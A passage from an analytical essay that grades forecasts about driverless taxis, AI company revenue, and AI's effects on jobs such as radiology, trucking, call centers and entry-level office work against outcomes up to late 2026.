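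He compares Waymo with his own company, whose warehouse robots work without remote operators. The comparison is a little unfair, since a warehouse robot moves slowly and any worker can grab it and move it, while a taxi has to cope with strangers on public streets.

The strongest evidence on his side is a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a worker to confirm, which a human driver would not need to do. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

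In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering", since Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means that a person takes full manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice, whose frequency companies keep secret. The first user agreed and added that a car needing help about every five miles, as Cruise's reportedly did, would not be level 4.

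So the figure critics most often cite doesn't rebut Brooks's claim. But his own figure is weak too, and nobody in the dispute produced one from Waymo. In January 2025 he cited unnamed reports that Waymo's cars received remote input every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that people believed it was every few miles.

The critics have a better argument in the engineering standards. In 2021, SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, added a definition of remote assistance. The definition distinguishes advising a car that is driving itself from remote driving, in which a person controls the car, and the standard allows such advice at level 4. Brooks can answer that this clarification came three years after his forecast and that the public never read the standard.

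#### How much does the help cost?

Brooks cares about remote assistance mainly because it cuts into the saving from having no driver. The size of the cut depends on three quantities, the average speed v, the distance m between requests, and the time t that a worker spends on each one:

workers needed per car = t × v ÷ m

Suppose a car averages 15 miles an hour in city traffic and requests help every two miles, taking half a minute of a worker's time each time. It would need a worker about 6% of the time, so one worker could serve up to 16 cars. At one request every five miles, one worker could serve up to 40. The speed and the half minute are assumptions, but Cruise admitted that people were intervening a few percent of the time, which is about what this calculation gives.

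Real staffing has to be higher, because requests arrive in bunches. The power cut is an extreme example, and it also shows that Waymo had far fewer workers on duty than cars on the road. So even if Brooks is right about how often the cars need help, remote advice probably costs a small fraction of what drivers would. A Hacker News user put Waymo's Jaguars at more than $150,000 each and guessed that vehicles and maintenance cost more than human help.

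Waymo may still be losing money. Its revenue was running at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, and Brooks thought it had probably spent well over $10 billion since it began. In January 2023 he called self-driving taxis "decades away from profitability", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. It is too early to tell whether he was right.

#### When did the rule appear?

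Brooks ruled out remote operation before Waymo succeeded. His forecasts of January 2018 don't mention remote workers, but a year later he added a note saying that a driverless service must have "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". Waymo had not yet carried the public without a driver, so he was not rescuing a forecast that had already failed. The note is a little narrower than his later rule against remote help, though, because a worker who tells a car to go around a truck isn't quite operating it.

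His recent use of the rule is harder to defend, because a forecaster shouldn't change definitions from one forecast to another. In July 2026 he relaxed the rule for the forecast about 50 cities, accepting "Waymo style services" as driverless because the world had changed. He did not relax it for the forecast about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off. The first forecast looked safe under either definition, while the second would have failed immediately under the relaxed one. Brooks is open about this, and since January 2025 he has used a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take much longer.

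### Grading the 2032 forecast

If a driverless service can use remote assistance, Brooks's forecast was wrong. From June 2024, anyone could take a Waymo between places of their choosing in San Francisco, seven and a half years before the earliest date he thought possible. He concedes that the service "looks and feels like" the one he described. His error is larger than seven and a half years, because that date was the start of the period in which he thought it might happen.

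If remote assistance is ruled out, no driverless service qualifies yet, and the forecast is open until 2032. The deadline will probably pass without one that does, since companies have little reason to remove a cheap safeguard entirely.

Brooks also objects that Waymo's cars choose exactly where to stop, sometimes half a block from the passenger's door. He describes a ride in August 2026 when the car left him in the wrong place even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. The complaint is real, but the original list contrasted marked stops, like those for buses, with what taxis and Uber do, and Waymo's service is clearly much closer to the second.

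He could make a better objection from his 2018 post, which said that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that the true test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Under that test, none of the services has arrived, and all of his forecasts hold. He has relied on this test much less than on the objection about remote assistance, perhaps because almost any young technology company would fail it. Amazon, for example, sold books for years before it made an annual profit.

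The definitions affect the enthusiasts as well, and a fair comparison has to use the same one for both camps.

| Forecast | If remote help is allowed | If remote help is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| GM: service in big cities in 2019 | 2½ years too early | Almost 7 years too early and counting |
| Brooks: restricted service in a major city no earlier than 2022 | Right, and it came that year | Right, and still to come |
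| Brooks: 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028 | Probably right | Right |
| Brooks: arbitrary pick-up and drop-off no earlier than 2032 | At least 7½ years too late | Open until 2032 |

The looser definition is better for judging commercial timing. Waymo's passengers pay to ride in a car with nobody at the wheel, so the service has reached the second stage of arrival, however many people work in the background. By this definition, Brooks made one of the largest errors of any skeptic, and it was about a physical machine, where skeptics are supposed to be strongest.

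Brooks expected a decade to pass between the first restricted service and one that could go anywhere in its area, with restricted services spreading to 50 cities in between. In San Francisco the gap was about two years, and the unrestricted service came long before restricted services had reached 50 cities. He was wrong because he assumed cities would help the cars by providing lanes and marked stops. Almost nobody worked on that, because companies wanted to build cars that could handle ordinary streets, and Waymo succeeded.

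Brooks accepted part of this in January 2022. He wrote that it had been "hubris" to think others would see the advantages of dedicated lanes and self-parking garages as he did. He also rescored his forecast about the first dedicated lane as too optimistic, because nobody was working on one. But he had been too pessimistic about what cars could do without such help.

### How far out each camp was

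Enthusiasts' forecasts for the first service were between two and a half and more than seven years too early, and Brooks's was right. GM's error is the smallest because Cruise eventually sold rides. Ford's and Musk's errors are still growing. If the public opening in Chandler in October 2020 counts as the first service, it came less than a year after GM's deadline and 15 months before Brooks's date, which would make GM's forecast closer than Brooks's. But Chandler is a suburb, and both forecasts were about a big city.

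The enthusiasts' errors are much larger on scale. No company has reached the numbers they forecast, so the error has to be estimated from growth. Waymo's fleet is slightly more than doubling each year. At that rate, its 4,488 cars would become a million in a little under eight years, in 2034. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 would then be about fourteen years too early, even if other companies' cars count toward his total.

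The same calculation works for Zimmer's forecast. Lyft gave more than 800 million rides in 2024, and Waymo is giving about 26 million a year as of late 2026. Waymo would need to grow about sixteenfold, or four more doublings, to match half of Lyft's total. It would get there around the end of 2030, nine years after Zimmer's deadline. This estimate is generous to Zimmer, who was writing about Lyft's own rides.

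Even Waymo, the company that succeeded, expected to grow sooner than it did. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced that they would build up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day. Production was due to start in 2020. Waymo had about 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025, and at its present growth rate it would have 20,000 cars of all kinds around the start of 2029, about six years late.

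All of these estimates make the strong assumption that the doubling will continue. New cities have to give permission, and Waymo hasn't yet shown that it can earn back the cost of each extra car. If growth slows, the enthusiasts' errors will be larger.

Brooks has done far better on scale. Waymo served five major cities at the end of 2025, so his date for ten cities was right, and probably no more than two years early. His forecast for 50 cities is also likely to hold, but it is less safe than he thought when he marked it correct in July 2026. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of that year, which would have meant growing fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. By November it already had 13 operating areas on one count and 15 on another, so it would need to grow three to four times.

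The count also depends on what counts as a city. The forecast covers about 50 of the 100 biggest cities, and Waymo's areas around Phoenix and San Francisco each include several of those. By city limits, the number it serves must already be well above 15. The recalls and the freeway ban make a sudden expansion unlikely, and reaching 50 by the end of 2027 would be extraordinary. But if Waymo gets there in 2028 or 2029, Brooks's forecast from ten years earlier will have been very close. His forecast of when one city would have an ordinary driverless taxi service was badly wrong.

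## Revenue: forecasts against what AI companies earned

Revenue forecasts are easier to grade than forecasts about driverless taxis, because people can argue for years about what counts as driverless. But AI companies publish two kinds of revenue figure, and confusing them can make a forecast look right when it was wrong by almost half.

### Total and annualized revenue

Total revenue is what a company took in over a past period, such as a quarter. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is what it would take in over a year at its current pace. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says companies typically calculate it by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12.

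When sales are growing quickly, the annualized figure is far above the year's total. If revenue grows at a steady pace and multiplies by g over the year, adding up all the sales along the way gives:

total for the year ÷ annualized revenue at year's end = (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln(g)

If a company's revenue grows steadily and doubles in a year, its total for the year is 72% of its annualized revenue at year-end. With 4.75-fold growth, the total is only 51%. Growth is never this steady in practice, but Anthropic had a similar gap in 2025, when it took in about $4.6 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and ended the year with annualized revenue of about $9 billion.

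| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized, end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Annualized, end of 2025 | About $20 billion | About $9 billion |
| Annualized, summer 2026 | Over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (July) |
| Annualized, fall 2026 | About $50 billion (end of September) | About $81 billion (end of October) |
| Total, third quarter of 2025 | About $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
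| Total, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Total, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |

OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly about $1 billion in August 2023. Anthropic's was $87 million in January 2024 and, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), reached $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May.

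Anthropic's quarterly totals come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Nolan (2026) summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is not listed, so its figures come from press reports. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

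The two columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the revenue from some of its partners, according to *OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng. Some of Anthropic's lead is therefore due to accounting. The difference matters less for checking forecasts, because forecasters were predicting the figures companies report.

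xAI, Musk's AI company, is much harder to follow. The three companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $30.4 billion, and subtracting the other two leaves only about $1 billion for xAI. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which reports revenue for a broader AI business. That business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth partly to leasing out computers and to buying Cursor, the code editor company that Zitron had thought was dying. Nobody outside SpaceX can tell how much came from xAI's own models.

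### What 421 forecasters expected for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest's survey asked people to forecast the three companies' combined annualized revenue a year later. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Most respondents expected AI to advance very quickly, so this large underestimate came mainly from enthusiasts.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting total of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the true total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

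The forecast would have been too low even with the correct baseline. A forecaster who started from $4.7 billion and predicted $16 billion expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, more than $8 billion below actual revenue. The faulty baseline lowered the forecast by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimate of growth by a further factor of 1.4, so in ratio terms each explains about half of the error.

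Epoch AI's own correction leaves a larger gap. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given them a forecast of only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.75-fold.

Some respondents may also have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant the total, and the other 22 didn't make it clear. But the starting figure was annualized, so anyone who simply multiplied it by an expected growth rate would still have forecast annualized revenue.

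#### Turning the miss into months

The actual figure was 1.9 times the forecast. Revenue grew 4.75-fold that year, so the formula for converting a ratio into time gives:

ln(1.9) ÷ ln(4.75) = 0.64 ÷ 1.56 = 0.41 years, or about five months

If growth had been steady, the three companies would have passed $16 billion in early August 2025, but the forecasters expected that at the end of December. With the corrected baseline, the error falls to about two and a half months.

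Five months is a large error for a forecast made only a year ahead, though it is far smaller than the errors about driverless cars. By the same measure, a forecast of no growth, or $6.4 billion, would have been exactly one year too late. The median respondent's error was therefore about two-fifths as large.

Which measure matters depends on how the forecast is used. An employer wondering when its competitors will be using AI can tolerate an error of five months, but a company that had ordered enough computers for $16 billion of sales could have served only about half of its customers.

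### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra finished third among the 421 respondents overall but did little better than the median on this question. In December 2024 Cotra forecast about $17 billion, and revenue reached that level about four and a half months sooner than Cotra expected. Reviewing the results a year later, Cotra wrote of having "completely bombed" the question and been "somewhat too bullish" about test scores but "much too bearish" about revenue.

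That is the reverse of the pattern Patel described. In previous years, Cotra had felt guilty of the more familiar mistake, but had not written down forecasts that could show whether this was true. A friend later suggested the higher baseline of $6.4 billion, and Cotra acknowledged that using it would have made the forecast only somewhat too low.

Cotra's first explanation was that she had misread the question. The three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so her forecast would have been nearly perfect as a prediction of the total. But she got the figure by multiplying the annualized baseline, and she rightly refused to take credit for the coincidence.

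Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra described this as roughly a fivefold increase, which must be a mistake, because $110 billion is 3.6 times the 2025 figure.

Cotra's median forecast already looks too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September and Anthropic's at the end of October add up to about $131 billion, without counting xAI. If Anthropic keeps growing as it did from July to October, and OpenAI as it did from the second quarter to the third, the two will reach nearly $170 billion by the end of December. The median would then be about three months too late, and it will be more than a month too late even if neither company grows at all. The result will almost certainly fall within Cotra's range of $60 billion to $300 billion, so Cotra was right to allow for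 a lot of uncertainty.

### AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner

Kokotajlo's group made the most accurate forecast of 2025 revenue. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of that year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. AI Futures Project counts this as one of the few measures that grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

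In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. Anthropic passed that figure between May and July, about half a year early. But the company in the scenario is also valued at $2.5 trillion, while Anthropic was aiming for about $1.4 trillion when it prepared to list its shares in November. That is about 45 times annualized revenue in the scenario, compared with about 17 times for Anthropic. On this evidence, enthusiasts overestimated investors' excitement and underestimated customers' spending, which weakens the view that share prices caused the whole boom.

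Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the one well-known forecast that was too high. When Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner extended that trend to about $10 billion by early 2025 and, for a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft, $100 billion by mid-2026. Aschenbrenner called the extrapolation naive, so it was closer to a rough estimate than a firm prediction.

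OpenAI's figure at the end of 2024 was $5.5 billion, so Aschenbrenner's sketch was already much too high within a few months. No AI developer had reached $100 billion by mid-2026. If Anthropic keeps growing at its recent pace, it would get there around the end of January 2027, about seven months late. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic is not the kind of company Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion at about the right time, but a combined total is an easier target than the one in the essay.

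| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median: three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months too late |
| Cotra: three companies, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.4 billion | 4½ months too late |
| AI 2027: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1 month too late |
| AI 2027: leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | About $81 billion by the end of October | About 6 months too late |
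| Cotra: three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | About $131 billion by the fall, without xAI | At least 1 month too late |
| Aschenbrenner: one company, mid-2026 | $100 billion | $65 billion in July | About 7 months too early |

Anthropic's own revenue forecast was too low, even though the company had an interest in high numbers. When it filed for its listing, a few days after a funding round in May 2026, it had told investors that annualized revenue would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). The July figure was $65 billion. Executives are usually more careful with investors than in interviews because investors can sue them, and companies like to beat their own targets. The incentive to exaggerate that critics see in Musk's and Amodei's predictions therefore doesn't apply to every kind of forecast.

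### The missing numbers from skeptics

A skeptic's row in that table would be hard to fill in because the best-known skeptics have mostly criticized companies' projections instead of offering their own. Brooks forecast dates, Marcus has forecast profits and valuations, and Covello asked whether the spending would ever earn a return. Marcus said in 2023 that the revenue "might never come" but named no amount or date. Zitron did give an amount, $30 billion a year, but it describes what language models would earn without the boom's financing, so he could dismiss any larger total as a product of that financing. Other skeptics may have published revenue forecasts that attracted less attention.

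The comparison on revenue is lopsided because it is mostly the enthusiasts who committed themselves to numbers, so their error is easier to measure. Most skeptics would probably have done worse, since they expected AI to earn less than the industry claimed and even the enthusiasts guessed too low. But a skeptic who thought AI was useless could still have forecast very high sales if they believed that managers would fall for the hype.

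Suppose a skeptic knew the correct baseline at the end of 2024 and expected revenue to double every year, which would be excellent growth in almost any other industry. The skeptic would have forecast $12.8 billion for the end of 2025, which was nearly seven months too late. That is only about two months worse than the median enthusiast's forecast.

The gap widens with time. The same skeptic would expect about $26 billion at the end of 2026, more than a year behind the real figure, which will probably be around $150 billion. One year of revenue is therefore weak evidence about which camp understands the technology better, but several years would show the difference clearly.

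### Losses and circular sales

Skeptics have replied that these figures show revenue, not profit, and that a company can find customers by selling computing for less than it costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of sales in the third quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

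A forecast that the revenue would never arrive is still wrong if companies earned that revenue by selling below cost, but the revenue is then weaker evidence of demand at prices that cover costs. If OpenAI raised its prices enough to cover its costs, some customers would leave, and nobody knows how many. OpenAI spent about $2.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $2.10 in the third, so its costs are at least growing more slowly than its sales. Anthropic, with higher revenue, came close to breaking even, so below-cost pricing can't explain most of the industry's growth.

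Critics also suspect that some of the revenue is circular, with AI companies and their cloud suppliers recording one another's spending as sales. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and that all three resell its models.

Suppose a hospital pays Google $100 to use Anthropic's model. Anthropic records the sale, Google keeps a share, and Anthropic spends part of the rest on Google's computers, which Google records as cloud revenue. Adding the two companies' AI revenue together would count some of the $100 twice. Anthropic's own revenue is still genuine, because the hospital's money came from outside the industry.

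The revenue is more doubtful when the buyer's money also comes from AI investors. If a startup raises $10 million from them and spends half of it on models, it is a paying customer only until the money runs out. When a cloud company invests in an AI developer and gets the cash back as payment for computing, this inflates the cloud company's sales, though not the developer's.

SpaceX's AI business reportedly has deals with Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's payments for leased computers count as SpaceX's AI revenue. Using that whole business in place of xAI to grade Cotra's 2026 forecast would raise the total by about $30 billion, some of which Anthropic had already collected from its own customers. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX's building program needs customers outside the technology sector. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in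 Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX did not disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such customers.

Without such disclosures, nobody can calculate the circular share of the industry's revenue. But 47% of the reported revenue would have to be spurious for the survey's $16 billion to have been the right figure for 2025. OpenAI brought in about two-thirds of that revenue, and ifeng reports that consumers provided about half of OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026. Sales to consumers aren't circular, because ChatGPT subscribers are not spending AI investors' money. If the consumer share was about the same in 2025, roughly 70% of the three companies' sales to businesses would have to be spurious. Circular sales may well have made the enthusiasts' underestimate look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

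### Slower growth in 2026

Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% to 47% by the third quarter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes the company's warning that growth may slow sharply.

The earlier rate could not have lasted, because it would have multiplied revenue 35-fold in a year. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year, almost the same as the combined growth in 2025 that surprised the forecasters. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but they explain only a small part of the slowdown, because growth would have been about 52% without them.

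The annualized figures are more worrying for Anthropic because they show changes in growth sooner than quarterly totals. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a growth rate of only about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's growth sped up over roughly the same period, after it cut prices aggressively and released new models. Some of Anthropic's lost growth may have gone to OpenAI, in which case the industry slowed less than Anthropic did.

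A collapse in sales next year would not make the forecasts for 2025 any less wrong, but it would matter a great deal for longer-range forecasts and for the companies. About $452 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments falls due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualized revenue in October. Annualized revenue would reach that level in about four months if it grew 2.3-fold a year, but would stay below it without growth.

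## Jobs and economic growth: forecasts against the record so far

Forecasts about jobs and growth concern the last of the four stages of arrival, which comes after revenue. Some are older than ChatGPT, and the most famous is Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images.

### Hinton on radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in the fall of 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

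The ten years ended in the fall of 2026, and American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. The number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Using a slightly lower pay figure, Mousa (*AI isn't replacing radiologists*) calculates that radiologists' income had risen 48% since 2015, or about 9% after inflation.

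Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if every American program had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2017, five classes would now be missing. The programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Without five classes of that size, the country would have about 6,000 fewer radiologists, or a sixth of the workforce.

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong on timing but not on direction, and he now expects AI and a radiologist to interpret most images together, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His first defense is weak because his advice was about the whole job, not one task within it. His second repeats the "early, not wrong" argument, but on jobs he has so far been wrong about direction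 too.

Hinton was closer to the truth about the task itself. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Some draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Others find particular abnormalities as well as trained radiologists do, and sometimes better.

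Very few of these tools work alone. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European Union clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that every other mammogram still goes to a radiologist, and that Vara's main supporting study tested AI working alongside radiologists rather than alone. But about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. If screening programs adopt the software widely, part of Hinton's forecast will come true in breast screening, some years late.

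### Why reading scans well did not remove the job

John Mongan, a radiologist who works on AI, told The Pennsylvania Gazette for its article *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology." Mousa's account supports him. Most models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. Their performance also falls by as much as 20 percentage points away from the hospital whose data trained them.

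Having a doctor check a computer's findings doesn't always help. Around 2000, American clinics began using an earlier kind of software to flag suspicious areas on mammograms. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms and found that the clinics using it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers.

Rules and insurance are a separate obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it because one defect could harm thousands of patients.

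Radiologists also do a lot besides reading scans. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising exams, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all of the reading and none of the other work, each scan would need 36% less of a radiologist's time, and the number of scans would have to grow by 56% to keep everyone busy. Imaging has grown that much before, rising 60% per insured patient between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems that made reading faster.

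One reader objected that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, and that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. This is a good objection, and insurance and payment rules probably protect those radiologists' jobs more than the variety of their work does.

The radiologist shortage doesn't show that AI has had no effect, either, since it might have been worse without AI. The American College of Radiology reports that imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists, and that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Americans are also getting older.

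### Truck drivers

Truck driving was the other standard example of a job that AI would eliminate. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the median AI researcher expected AI to drive a truck better than a person by 2027. In 2017, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that driverless trucks could cut the demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030.

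Neither forecast's deadline has passed, but one will probably prove much more accurate than the other. The company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in the spring of 2025, so the researchers may turn out to be roughly right about AI's ability to drive trucks, at least on highways. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million jobs for drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and about 2.2 million in 2024. The forum's estimate assumed that companies would adopt driverless trucks quickly, and they have not. The number of drivers now looks very unlikely to halve by 2030.

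### Call centers and Klarna

Customer service lacks radiology's legal protection, and chatbots are good at it. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had cared too much about cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one. But it kept using the chatbot, which it said was doing the work of 853 agents by late 2025.

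Altman went further and said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) compares this claim with growth in the Philippines. Altman gave no date, but figures on call center jobs show the trend.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The firm has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. Employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent of those declines is the steepest.

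The timing and a comparison with other office work are both consistent with an effect from AI. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT came out, call center employment stalled or shrank while those other jobs kept growing. Half of the call center workers who move to other jobs stay in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

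The size of the fall is also plausible. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant let support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every agent improved that much and customers had the same number of problems, companies would need 13% fewer agents. A 5.3% fall could result if only some companies used such tools, or if cheaper support led companies to offer more of it.

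In the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call center work, contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to their industry association. These figures and Revelio's could both be right if companies are moving work from expensive countries to cheap ones while the total shrinks. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the economist Torsten Slok's argument that AI is increasing offshore call center work.

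But the Philippine industry has also lowered its expectations for job growth. It had hoped for 2.5 million workers across all its outsourcing businesses by 2028, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4% a year. The Straits Times attributes part of the cut to unrealistic earlier targets, and notes that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

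### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from records at the payroll company ADP, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the less exposed ones since late 2022. An update with data through June 2026 found that the young workers were still behind, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call their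 results early and descriptive, and don't claim to prove that AI was the cause.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its rate from 2005 to 2019. Actual white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has risen by 4.4 million.

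The decline began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced anyone with AI. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree are better explanations for its start, and the report mentions both. AI may account for more of the later decline. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed.

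Economists who look at all workers mostly find that AI has had little effect on jobs. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effects on the labor market small and mixed so far, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers even claims of harm to particular groups premature.

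These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labor force, so a real problem for them could be hard to see in the totals. Weak hiring also raises unemployment more slowly than layoffs do. The customer support study is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, because its AI assistant helped inexperienced workers most, which should make beginners more attractive to employers. One explanation may be that a company can use the same assistant to get by with fewer beginners.

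Even if AI caused the entire 13% gap, the gap grew by roughly 5% a year. Entry-level office employment would have to fall by about 18% a year from December 2026 until May 2030 for Amodei's figure to come true. He said "could", as Altman said "may" about agents, so he will have an excuse if it doesn't. It is still fair to treat the claim as a forecast, because he offered it as a warning to prepare for.

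### Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu on growth

In March 2023, the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. Acemoglu, whom Goldman interviewed for Covello's report, gave a much lower estimate in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He expected AI to raise American total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He expected output to rise somewhat more, by roughly 1% to 1.5%, because AI also leads firms to invest.

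Acemoglu's method is simple enough to check by hand:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The 4.6% share of all tasks is the product of two estimates. Earlier research suggested that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Another study suggested that using AI would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those.

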